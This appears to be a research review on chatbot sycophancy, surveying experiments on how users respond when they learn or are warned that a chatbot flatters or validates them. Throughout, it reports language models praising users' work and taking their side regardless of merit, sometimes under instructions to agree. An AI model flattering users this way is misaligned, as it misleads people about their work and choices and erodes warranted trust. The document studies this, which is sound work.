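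Commenting on flattery by salespeople in a Florida State University article (2007), Darke said that even when a compliment has no obvious motive, such as making a sale, "we are programmed to assume the worst". Chatbot users do not seem to start out with this suspicion, since many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called sycophantic models fair or objective. But some of the Reddit posters who had noticed the flattery suspected a business motive, and people who reach that conclusion may react much as they would to a dishonest advertiser.

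Longoni and colleagues studied how distrust spreads from one AI to another. In 13 studies with 3,724 people, participants read about a mistake by an algorithm or a person, usually one working for a government, and judged how likely another algorithm or person was to make a mistake. One study used a news story about Arkansas, which had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants who read that an algorithm was responsible rated the likelihood that an algorithm in Kentucky would also miscalculate at 5.32 on a seven-point scale. Those who read that a person was responsible rated the likelihood that a person in Kentucky would do so at 4.84. Technology workers showed a similar gap, and in another study the gap was just as large among people who knew more about AI.

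This seems to happen because people see algorithms as all alike. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than human officials are (5.60 versus 4.46 out of 7). In a later study, some participants also read that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common. For them, the gap between algorithms and people shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision.

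Parents who read that an algorithm had miscalculated family benefits in Michigan were less willing to apply for the same benefits in their own state, if an algorithm handled them there, than parents who read the equivalent story about a person. These studies show that an algorithm's failure reduces trust in other algorithms more than a person's failure reduces trust in other people, but they don't show that the distrust of algorithms is excessive. The participants who read about a person may have been too forgiving.

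Whether it is a mistake to let distrust spread from one system to others depends on how similar they are. State agencies buy or build their software separately, so a fault in Arkansas's system is weak evidence of one in Kentucky's. Chatbots have more in common. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excess praise in all four models they tested, so someone who catches ChatGPT flattering them is sensible to become wary of compliments from Claude. They would need some further reason to stop believing what Claude tells them about chemistry.

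### A chatbot that always agreed

In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, participants wrote a first answer, checked it with a chatbot if they wished, and then gave a final answer, except that they had to use the chatbot for the first question. Half of them had the standard ChatGPT and half had a customised version instructed to agree with the user. After each question, half of each group saw the right answer.

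Of the 50 participants given the agreeable chatbot, 29 (58%) consulted and followed it on all three questions, compared with 47 of 50 (94%) given the standard one. In questionnaires, users of the agreeable chatbot reported less trust in language models than before, while users of the standard one reported more. The drop was at most one point on a five-point scale, and it was statistically significant only among people who saw the right answers.

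Those participants' experience was fairly close to discovering flattery, since they consulted the chatbot and then had a chance to learn that its agreement meant nothing. However, they learned only about false agreement on facts, and they had used the chatbot for less than half an hour.

The loss of trust in Carro's results was justified. A chatbot that confirms every guess provides no information about Napoleon, so the right response is to ignore it. The behavioural figures may understate how many participants did so. The chatbot repeated each participant's own first answer, so anyone who consulted it, dismissed it and kept that answer counted as having followed it. This could explain why, of the 16 participants who never saw the right answers and followed the chatbot on all three questions, 15 said that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate.

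The distrust also didn't spread very far. Most users of the agreeable chatbot said they would keep using language models, and 38% said they would do so under different conditions, such as with the standard ChatGPT. Many saw the flattery as a quirk of the customised version. One weakness of the sample is that Carro rejected another 70 participants, some for not following instructions and some because the chatbot gave them accurate answers instead of agreeable ones.

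These results differ from those of Cheng and colleagues and of Naveed and Fain, whose participants trusted sycophantic models more. Those participants were discussing personal conflicts and policy questions, which have no answer key, and Carro describes the agreement in the 2024 experiment as highly exaggerated. An experiment in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) helps explain why the exaggeration matters. It involved 224 people and four kinds of chatbot, which were either complimentary or neutral in tone and either shifted towards the user's opinion or kept to their own. Shifting made the complimentary chatbots seem less authentic and reduced trust in them, but it increased trust in the neutral ones. Agreement therefore seems to increase trust most when nothing draws attention to it.

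*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people judge a model's written reasoning, found a similar divide. Participants who spotted an error trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as if the reasoning had been sound. They noticed omissions less often than contradictions or invented facts. This suggests that flattery can be hard to catch, because a flattering review can mislead by leaving out the faults.

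### Reliance after a language model's errors

If people overcorrect after discovering that a chatbot is unreliable, the overcorrection should show when a language model gives them several wrong answers in a row. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. For the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer.

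In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. On the last question, 95% switched if the model had always been right and 80% if it had been right half the time. Even when it had been wrong all four times, 61% still switched, which suggests they lowered their trust too little. The students felt unsure about the last question, which made them easier to sway, so the third experiment ended with the question each participant had answered most confidently and correctly. On that question, 21% gave in to a model that had always been wrong, compared with 67% for one that had always been right.

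Those figures are for people who received feedback; without it, a model's record of errors made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, a model that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of participants on the last question, and one that had always been right persuaded 90%. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants could judge advisers without feedback, but they were guessing the dates of historical events, and an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is easy to dismiss. Jones and colleagues suggest that a language model can make an implausible answer sound convincing. Users who ask a chatbot about their own poems or plans also seldom get prompt feedback on whether it was right.

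The fourth experiment offers more support for the idea that people judge machines harshly. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record, but only 55% after being right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. A mixed record thus reduced the machine's influence far more than a person's, much as in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies.

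Yet the loss of trust in GPT-5 was hardly excessive. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser who is right half the time is no more useful than a coin toss, so people ought to have lost a good deal of trust in it. The people who failed to adjust were those with human advisers. Trust in GPT-5 also started much higher. People sided with it in 83% of the first disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers, and even with a mixed record it persuaded slightly more people than a human with the same record.

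This high starting point helps explain a well-known disagreement in the research. Jones and colleagues note that Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people sometimes trust an algorithm too much, a tendency known as algorithm appreciation. In the airline study, too, most participants chose the model if they had not seen it make any forecasts. People may expect a lot from a machine until they see its mistakes. If so, a steep fall after a discovery may only bring trust down to where it should have been from the start.

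There is also some evidence from everyday use. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements by chatbots. Their trust had not changed in 49% of cases, had fallen slightly in 20% and a lot in 31%. Ryser and colleagues conclude that such errors do not generally lead to blanket mistrust.

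Most of these responses are recollections, but a few respondents apparently first learned of the problem from an example in the survey. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now made them feel insecure. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, wondered whether to give it up altogether. A user who discovers flattery might feel something similar. Both reactions are reasonable at first, since neither person could know which of the old AI answers were false. They would become overcorrection if the two kept rejecting answers they had checked and found to be sound.

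### How much distrust is too much

People probably react less harshly to flattery than to a bad forecast. A missed forecast is obvious and disappointing, while a compliment is pleasant and evidence may never contradict it. Flattery can also make people more receptive. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, flattering the participant was the tactic most strongly correlated with changing their mind, although the flattery may not have caused the change.

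On the other hand, discovering flattery can discredit months of praise at once. Participants in the forecasting and chatbot experiments saw errors one at a time and could keep a rough count. Someone who reads a company's announcement that its model has been flattering people learns that the praise was inflated, but not which compliments or by how much. None of these experiments tested that kind of discovery, which could well produce a stronger reaction than a few wrong answers in a laboratory.

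Telling overcorrection from a justified fall in trust requires knowing what the user loses by trusting the AI less. In the airline study, the loss was 19 cents per forecast. A user loses almost nothing by ignoring compliments from a flattering AI like the one in the draft-review example, but loses more by also ignoring its rare criticism or its good answers on other subjects. Some of the Reddit users who withdrew still used AI for practical tasks and may have lost very little.

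Overcorrection could matter even if it is uncommon, because it is hard for the user to notice. Someone who has given up on the chatbot never sees the answers it would have got right, so they have little reason to reconsider. Users who still believe the flattery, by contrast, will probably show their work to an editor or investor at some point, and may hear a franker opinion.

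## The view that knowing about flattery does not remove its influence

A user can stop believing a chatbot's compliments and still be swayed by them. On this view, people who learn about the flattery trust the chatbot less but keep most of the confidence it gave them, for example in their business plan or their side of a quarrel. A questionnaire about trust would miss this undercorrection, because their trust in the chatbot would have fallen.

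Before chatbots, researchers in psychology and marketing studied people who knew, or could easily see, that the praise they received was empty. In 2026, several teams put warnings on chatbots and measured whether the warnings made users less easily swayed. Nearly all of these participants knew about the flattery before or during it, so the evidence concerns forewarning and applies only by extension to users who discover the flattery afterward.

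### Praise that people know to be empty

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether a computer's flattery affects people who know it is empty. The 41 participants each worked with a computer on a task. One group received praise they believed was a response to their work, another received praise they had been told was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received neutral comments. Compared with the neutral group, the people who knew the praise was empty felt better, liked the computer more and thought they had done better at the task, much like the people who believed the praise.

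The most important result is that participants rated their own performance more highly after praise they knew had no connection with it. Such praise gave them no reason to change their opinion, so some of its effect clearly survived the knowledge that it was empty. It is unclear whether that knowledge weakened the effect. With only about 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of around one standard deviation, and could have missed a sizeable gap between believed and empty praise.

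Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta proposed an explanation for such results in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). They drew on the theory of dual attitudes, which holds that a person can have two evaluations of the same thing at once. A compliment first produces a quick, favourable reaction to the flatterer, called the implicit attitude. If the person then notices an ulterior motive, such as a shop wanting their custom, they form a less favourable, considered judgement, called the explicit attitude. The first reaction remains alongside this judgement, and either can guide what the person does later.

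In one study described by HKUST, 55 students read a leaflet in which a fictional department store blatantly flattered them. Chan and Sengupta measured their instant and more considered responses to questions about the store, then asked again three days later about their attitudes and whether they would buy anything there. Across the paper's studies, the favourable implicit attitude persisted alongside the discounted explicit one. The implicit attitude also had more influential consequences, according to the abstract in the American Marketing Association's *Even phony flattery helps close deals*. According to the journal's summary, which appears in Neuroscience Marketing's *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere*, the first reaction could matter more in its delayed effects and resistance to attack.

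If chatbot flattery works the same way, a user who has seen through the compliments might call the chatbot insincere today but return to it next week, when they are no longer making the effort to correct for the flattery. However, unlike a chatbot's praise, the leaflet was a single mass-produced message, and the students were evaluating the shop, not their own taste in clothes. The results are therefore better evidence that people keep liking a flatterer they have seen through than that they keep believing the flattery.

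### Warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people discussing conflicts from their own lives. Each participant recalled a dispute like one of four examples, such as leaving someone out or meddling in another person's business, and talked it over with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about one.

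All participants used the same chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a sycophancy warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. The banner stayed on screen throughout. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and how far they had been in the right, and answered three questions about making amends, such as whether they should apologise.

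Ibrahim and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary. The table compares each of the two explicit warnings to having no banner. The last two rows include 95% confidence intervals, which give the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

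| Measure | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

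The effects in the first four rows are all small but statistically significant. An effect of d = −0.18 means that about 57% of the unwarned participants trusted the chatbot more than the typical participant who saw the warning did. None of the effects in the last two rows is distinguishable from zero. Simply stating that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect in either respect, and no banner measurably reduced how understood, validated or cared for people felt.

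People can also lower their trust without a warning if the validation is plain enough. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had people rate replies that validated a user to five different degrees. As intended, the raters noticed the increase in sycophancy, and they trusted replies in the middle of the range more than those at either end. Most of the students in Bo and colleagues' debugging study, who were receiving the agreement themselves, missed it. But Yu and Rau measured how people see a reply, and the results of Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this can change without much change in how the reply influences them.

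Ibrahim and colleagues may not have firmly established that explicit warnings make no meaningful difference to people's judgement. Before the experiment, they chose d = 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and they would conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if the confidence interval excluded a benefit that large. Of the four intervals for the explicit warnings, only the one for the longer warning's effect on willingness to make amends met this standard. The warnings could have reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.19 or 0.20, and the shorter one could have increased willingness to make amends by as much as 0.17.

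The contrast between perception and influence also partly reflects the cutoff for statistical significance. The warnings changed perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and people's belief that they had been right by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not, although these effects are nearly the same size. If the true effect on that belief were 0.09, an experiment with about 650 people per group would detect it little more than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,900 people per group. The contrast is more convincing for willingness to make amends, where one estimated effect is slightly positive and the other is practically zero.

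The warnings may therefore have helped a little, but they probably left most of the influence in place. The experiment had no group with an honest chatbot, so it did not directly measure how much influence there was to remove. Cheng and colleagues' earlier live chats, on which Ibrahim and colleagues modelled theirs, allow a rough estimate. In those chats, the sycophantic chatbot left people about 25% more convinced that they had been right, or about one point on a seven-point scale if the comparison group averaged 4. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.6, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be 0.14 of a point, and even the most favourable value in the interval, 0.20, would be only a third of a point.

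Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), which similarly found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produced in political discussions. This suggests that the failure is not limited to personal quarrels, where people may be especially reluctant to admit fault. However, the result contrasts with two other papers from 2026, in which warnings worked rather well on political subjects.

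### Warnings that weakened a persuasive chatbot

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that goal. Participants rated the policy before and after a conversation of two to six rounds. A control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group saw a card with an official "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner during it. A third group saw the same badge on a card that also said the chatbot was trying to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its purpose. Their banner repeated that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion".

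In the control group, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made no practical difference, as support rose by 13.1 points in that group. Support rose by only 6.3 points among those who learned the chatbot's purpose and instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate this protective effect at d = 0.25, and their estimates were in the same direction for all 60 policies.

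Participants who had seen the instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative and reported arguing back more in their heads. They felt slightly colder towards the chatbot but no angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group. These results are consistent with persuasion knowledge, the idea that people resist influence when they recognise an attempt to influence them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr do not claim to have shown that arguing back caused the resistance, because they asked about it only after measuring attitudes.

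Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a similar result after giving participants much less information. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a short text before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their political views. According to the text, language models can make honest mistakes but can also "have motives beyond just providing accurate information", and people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, and some participants also learned which way it would argue.

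Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1%, with a confidence interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. Also telling people the direction of the argument made no significant difference. Trust in generative AI, measured before and after the conversation, fell by less than a point out of 100 relative to the unwarned group, also not a significant difference. The sycophancy experiment found nearly the opposite pattern, in which trust fell but influence persisted.

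The reversal is partly due to differences in what the researchers measured. Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in generative AI in general, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the particular chatbot each participant used. Someone can distrust a chatbot that is trying to persuade them politically without losing trust in generative AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which also asked about the particular chatbot, people's opinion of it fell along with its influence.

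The effects on influence are also closer than the headline figures suggest. Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced attitude change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw no warning shifted by 8.4 points on average, so the reduction was about a quarter, not a half. This check is rough because the two averages weight the topics differently, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact percentage. If answers varied as much as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, where the standard deviation was about 26 points, a 2-point reduction would be d = 0.08, the same size as the effect on people's belief that they had been right, which Ibrahim and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

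Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect because they had measured each person's view before the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues measured it only afterwards, so differences in people's prior views added noise. Quite possibly, a general warning moves people by a similarly small amount in both settings. It would then remove a good part of a political chatbot's influence, which is modest to begin with, but only a very small part of a sycophantic chatbot's. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's effect was about three times as large and is harder to explain this way. Something about their disclosure, or about persuasion rather than flattery, seems to have mattered.

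### Why a warning might fail against flattery

The warnings that worked mentioned motives. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants what the chatbot was trying to do, and even Orchinik and Rand's general text raised the possibility of manipulation. Ibrahim and colleagues' banner described a tendency to agree without suggesting a motive. A person who reads that a chatbot "may" validate them can take it as a quirk of manner. In Chan and Sengupta's study, however, students could plainly see a motive, and it affected only their considered judgement of the store.

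A better disclosure of purpose might therefore help, although it is unclear what it should say. A campaign that instructs a chatbot to win votes can state that purpose in a sentence. Most flattery comes from training that rewarded users' approval, so telling people that the chatbot "is trying to please you" would be a simplification. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that the details may matter less than mentioning a motive, since people who also learned which way the chatbot would argue were no better protected. But that comparison came from a single experiment with imprecise estimates.

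Another difference is that the chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments argued against whatever the participant believed at the start, unless they were near the middle of the scale. A person who heeded the warning could keep their original belief. A sycophantic chatbot argues for what the user already thinks or would like to think, so heeding the warning means becoming less sure of their own view. In a quarrel, it may mean owing someone an apology. This probably makes the chatbot's influence harder to resist, and it fits Marvel and Ju's result, in which the chatbot discussed politics but took the user's side.

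Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data offer some evidence against this explanation. Their chatbot argued for an assigned policy whatever the participant thought of it, and they found no evidence that the effect of disclosing the chatbot's intent varied with people's initial support. If a warning mainly helped people defend what they already believed, it should have helped opponents of a policy more than supporters. However, this finding may not apply to flattery, because mild support for a tax policy is quite different from wanting to have been right in an argument with one's sister.

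Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery is harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns the user's view of themselves, and that it may work through feelings. Explicit warnings changed people's assessments of the chatbot, but participants felt just as understood and cared for as without them. If the influence comes from that feeling, a warning that addresses the user's judgement would not remove it. Consistent with this, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found in separate experiments that validation drove people's enjoyment of a sycophantic AI, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. This resembles Chan and Sengupta's account, except that feeling validated takes the place of the implicit attitude. The parallel remains a guess because no one in these chatbot experiments measured instant reactions separately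 from considered ones.

Some users may also accept that the chatbot flatters people but believe that the praise they received was earned. Ibrahim and colleagues point to the third-person effect, the tendency to think that a bias affects others more than oneself. Their study used a banner warning that the chatbot may agree with people even when they are wrong, so a participant who was sure of being right could conclude that the warning did not apply. That would be a mistake, because if the chatbot would have taken their side either way, its agreement is no evidence for anyone, including people who happen to be right. To make this clear, a banner would have to tell users that they would have heard the same thing if they had been wrong.

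Watching the chatbot flatter someone else might be more effective. In a later paper, *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who see another person receive a compliment that seems sincere. Observers may approve of the flatterer on reflection, but they also spontaneously compare themselves with the recipient, and Chan and Sengupta argue that this makes their first reaction less favourable. A user who sees ChatGPT call a rival's feeble plan brilliant may therefore lose some of the warm feeling that a banner does not remove, and also learn how readily ChatGPT uses the word. Many of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study had also discovered the flattery through comparisons, although they mostly compared chatbots with each other rather than one user's praise with another's.

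Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label could backfire by giving people a false sense that they understand the system and can therefore rely on it safely. Their data provide little support for this, since the warned participants were, if anything, slightly less convinced that they had been right.

People may also lose all trust in the chatbot but keep the reasons it gave them. Suppose it tells a user that their friend should have raised the problem months ago. The user can judge this argument for themselves, and it may seem just as sound after they learn that the chatbot takes everyone's side. They are unlikely to think of the points the friend would have made, which the chatbot left out, so their conclusion may not change much.

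The same consideration makes Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's remaining 6.3 points hard to interpret. Half of the chatbot's influence survived a very full disclosure, which appears to strongly support the view that knowledge does not remove influence. But the chatbot had argued with facts and studies, some of which may have been good reasons for people to change their minds. Working out how much of the shift was undercorrection would require knowing how good that evidence was. A compliment that a chatbot would have given anyone is not evidence about a user's work, so any effect it still has on the user's opinion of that work is an error.

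### Why discovery could have a different effect

All of the chatbot participants who were warned in these experiments got the warning before the first reply. They could read sceptically from the start, like the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment they reported doing so. A person who finds out after three months of compliments may already have told friends about a plan the AI praised, or left a job for it. If warnings hardly help people who get them in time, they seem unlikely to do more for people who get them late.

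But discovery usually gives users more information than a warning does. From a banner, users learn only that a chatbot may flatter people. The start-up founder who tested ChatGPT with bad ideas had evidence about their own chatbot and their own kind of work, so they had much less reason to think the warning was meant for others. Users can also discover that the praise was routine, which they could not learn from the banner. If warnings fail mainly because users do not apply them to themselves, discovery could succeed where warnings failed. But how users find out should make little difference if warnings fail because the good feeling survives any correction.

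The effect of discovering flattery may also fade over time. Chan and Sengupta's account implies that correcting for flattery takes effort while the first reaction does not, so a user's confidence might fall when they learn of the flattery and then gradually return. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that even the disclosure that worked in their study could become less effective as people get used to it. Ibrahim and colleagues, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and Orchinik and Rand all stopped measuring at the end of the session, so they would have missed any later return of confidence.

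Ibrahim and colleagues came close to observing how people respond when they discover that a chatbot's validation was not sincere. At the end of the experiment, they told all participants that the chatbot's stance had been assigned and was not a real judgement of anyone's behaviour. This was news to the group that had seen no warning banner. But participants had already answered the last questions about their conflict, so the study did not measure how much of the unwarned group's confidence that they had been in the right survived the disclosure. Older research into beliefs that outlast a debriefing has more to offer on that question.

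## The view that users learn to discount only the praise

On this view, people who discover that a chatbot flatters them discount its praise but still benefit from its good advice on chemistry or code, much as a house buyer can ignore an estate agent's adjectives and still believe the floor plan.

The evidence is indirect because no participant in the studies discovered that an AI had been flattering them. The studies cover how people interpret kind reviewers and optimistic stock analysts, how they trust machines that do some jobs well and others badly, and how models respond to instructions that users recommend to one another.

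### Kind reviewers and inflated stock ratings

People receive overly kind feedback from each other long before they use a chatbot, and they seem to learn how to interpret it. In *Performance-Feedback*, Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2026) studied this with 847 people in the United Kingdom, who each wrote a short essay inspired by a picture. Ten evaluators graded each essay from 1 to 5. For most writers, one randomly chosen evaluator also wrote comments without revealing the grade. Writers predicted their average grade after finishing the essay and again after reading the comments.

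The comments on weak essays were too kind. The researchers had 123 other evaluators write about an essay in confidence, then used a language model to score the tone of all the comments from −1 to 1. For essays graded 1 or 2, the confidential comments averaged about −0.4, while comments addressed to the writer averaged about 0, about the same as confidential comments on essays graded 3. The best essays got similar comments either way. This narrowed the difference in tone between comments on weak and good essays, which is harder to correct for than if all the comments had been inflated by the same amount.

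The 561 writers whose beliefs the researchers analysed nevertheless moved their estimates towards their evaluator's grade, without ever seeing it. Estimates moved by 0.46 of a point for each point of difference between that grade and what the writer had expected. Moving by 0.53 would have matched the final grades better, so writers slightly underused the feedback. When the evaluator's grade was about what they had expected, the kind wording did not raise their estimate.

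That is a good performance by people with no special training, especially when vanity might have interfered. But the evaluators' comments gave them plenty of information. Tone and grade correlated at 0.62, and in a fairly typical comment on an essay graded 3, the evaluator called it enjoyable but also mentioned its muddled flow and unimaginative language. A writer could skip the pleasantries and read the criticism. Chatbot praise varies much less with merit, and a flattering review may leave out the faults.

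The writers were also dealing with a familiar bias. Most people know from school reports and tactful friends that a "good attempt" may not be very good, whereas someone who discovers a chatbot's flattery has to adjust to a bias they had not expected. The writers' beliefs were accurate but did not fully determine their choices. Some writers could choose between a bonus for ranking in the top three of ten and a lottery with a 30% chance of the same bonus. Benoît and colleagues found that feedback affected this choice partly by encouraging the writers, separately from changing their beliefs, and that men responded less to the encouragement than women did.

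Stock analysts inflate their ratings too. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, compared analysts' recommendations with trades on the New York Stock Exchange, using trade size to tell large investors from small ones. Large investors read each rating as about one step worse than its wording. They bought after a "strong buy", did little after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Small investors largely took the words literally, buying after either kind of "buy" and doing little after a "hold". Large investors, but not small ones, discounted a rating further when the analyst's firm had underwritten the company's shares.

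Large investors are mostly institutions, whose staff see many ratings and how the shares perform afterwards, know how analysts' employers make money, and can compare a rating with their own research. A small investor may have little to go on but the word "buy". Trading data cannot show which of these advantages matters most. The essay writers had none of them and still did well, which suggests that experience with a particular kind of inflated language can make up for a lack of expertise. Many chatbot users are probably closer to the small investors, because they have had less chance to learn how good a piece of work usually is when ChatGPT calls it "brilliant" than when a teacher calls it a "good effort".

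The trades show that large investors discounted the ratings, but not that they went on trusting the analysts' other work. Selective discounting requires both.

### Trust in one part of a system

Research on automation is more informative about trust in the other outputs, because operators often work with several automatic functions of different quality. Their trust is component-specific if they judge each function by its own record, and system-wide if they merge the records, so that a fault in one function reduces their reliance on all of them.

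In *Trust in Automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a simulated process plant whose automatic controls sometimes performed badly. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. In *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, Keller and Rice (2010) found that people distinguished less between parts of a system. Their participants performed a simulated flight task while monitoring gauges with automated aids. When one aid was unreliable, people treated a perfectly reliable one as if it were unreliable too.

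Perhaps people who are busy steering can't spare the attention to judge each part's reliability separately. For chatbots, though, both results suggest that distrust will spread beyond the praise. Praise for an essay and an answer about chemistry come from the same model in the same window, so users are likely to see them as functions of a single component. Even in Muir and Moray's experiment, distrust spread between functions of the same component.

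*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gives some idea of how much trust in an AI assistant carries over between tasks. In its experiment, 240 people in the United States used the same assistant to spot grammatical errors, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with the tasks in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of a task's ten rounds, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and rated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

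Participants who finished one task with a rating 10 points higher began the next with a rating about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. If distrust of flattery carried over at the lower rate, a user whose confidence in a chatbot's reviews fell by 40 points would trust it about 12 points less on an unrelated task. The discounting would then be largely, but not perfectly, selective.

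Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over of trust between tasks as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, since an assistant that gets most grammar questions wrong gives some reason to doubt its travel plans. More worryingly, participants changed their ratings only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes after each right or wrong answer. They were slow to correct a mistaken level of trust even though they saw the right answer every time.

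### Skipping the compliments

Some of the Reddit users who noticed ChatGPT's flattery had learned to skip the compliments and read the rest. Skipping the compliments removes the flattering tone but not any agreement built into the content. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment under way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which researchers vary both the tone and the agreement, and ask users how much sycophancy they recognise. It could show whether people who recognise the flattering tone also correct for the agreement.

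The rule-discovery experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* shows why the content matters. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and said how sure they were. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sets, one at a time, and they guessed again after each. The rule was simply that all three numbers were even, but 2-4-6 invites narrower guesses, such as numbers that go up by two. Five versions of the chatbot chose the later sets in different ways:

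| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, with instructions to praise the user | 11.8% |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot, and three and a half times as often as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. Their confidence also fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale. Users of the ordinary chatbot became 5 points more confident, although nearly all of them were wrong.

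Ignoring the compliments would not have helped them. Someone who thinks the numbers go up by two learns almost nothing from seeing 8-10-12, however plainly the chatbot presents it. The example fits the rule and does not look like flattery. People did no worse with the chatbot instructed to praise them than with the ordinary one, which also suggests that the harm came from the choice of examples.

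The puzzle was abstract and had low stakes, and Batista and Griffiths did not tell participants about the bias. People who knew about it might have asked for an example that broke the rule they had guessed, but only if they realised that the chatbot's flattery could affect which numbers it showed them as well as how warmly it responded to their guesses.

### Asking for harsher criticism

Other users try to stop the flattery by telling the chatbot to be critical. One user quoted in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, adjusted their instructions for several weeks and was "quite satisfied" with the result. This satisfaction is weak evidence that the instructions worked, because people also like sycophantic answers. Criticism from a chatbot told to be harsh can also be as uninformative as its earlier praise.

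The rule-discovery experiment gives one reason for doubt. Fewer than half as many people discovered the rule with the chatbot that contradicted their guesses as with the one that ignored them. Batista and Griffiths report no test of this difference, but with about 100 people in each group, a gap of 15 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. This may be because the examples a chatbot uses to contradict a guess still depend on that guess. To refute "goes up by two", for instance, it might offer 2-8-14, which doesn't rule out "even numbers in rising order".

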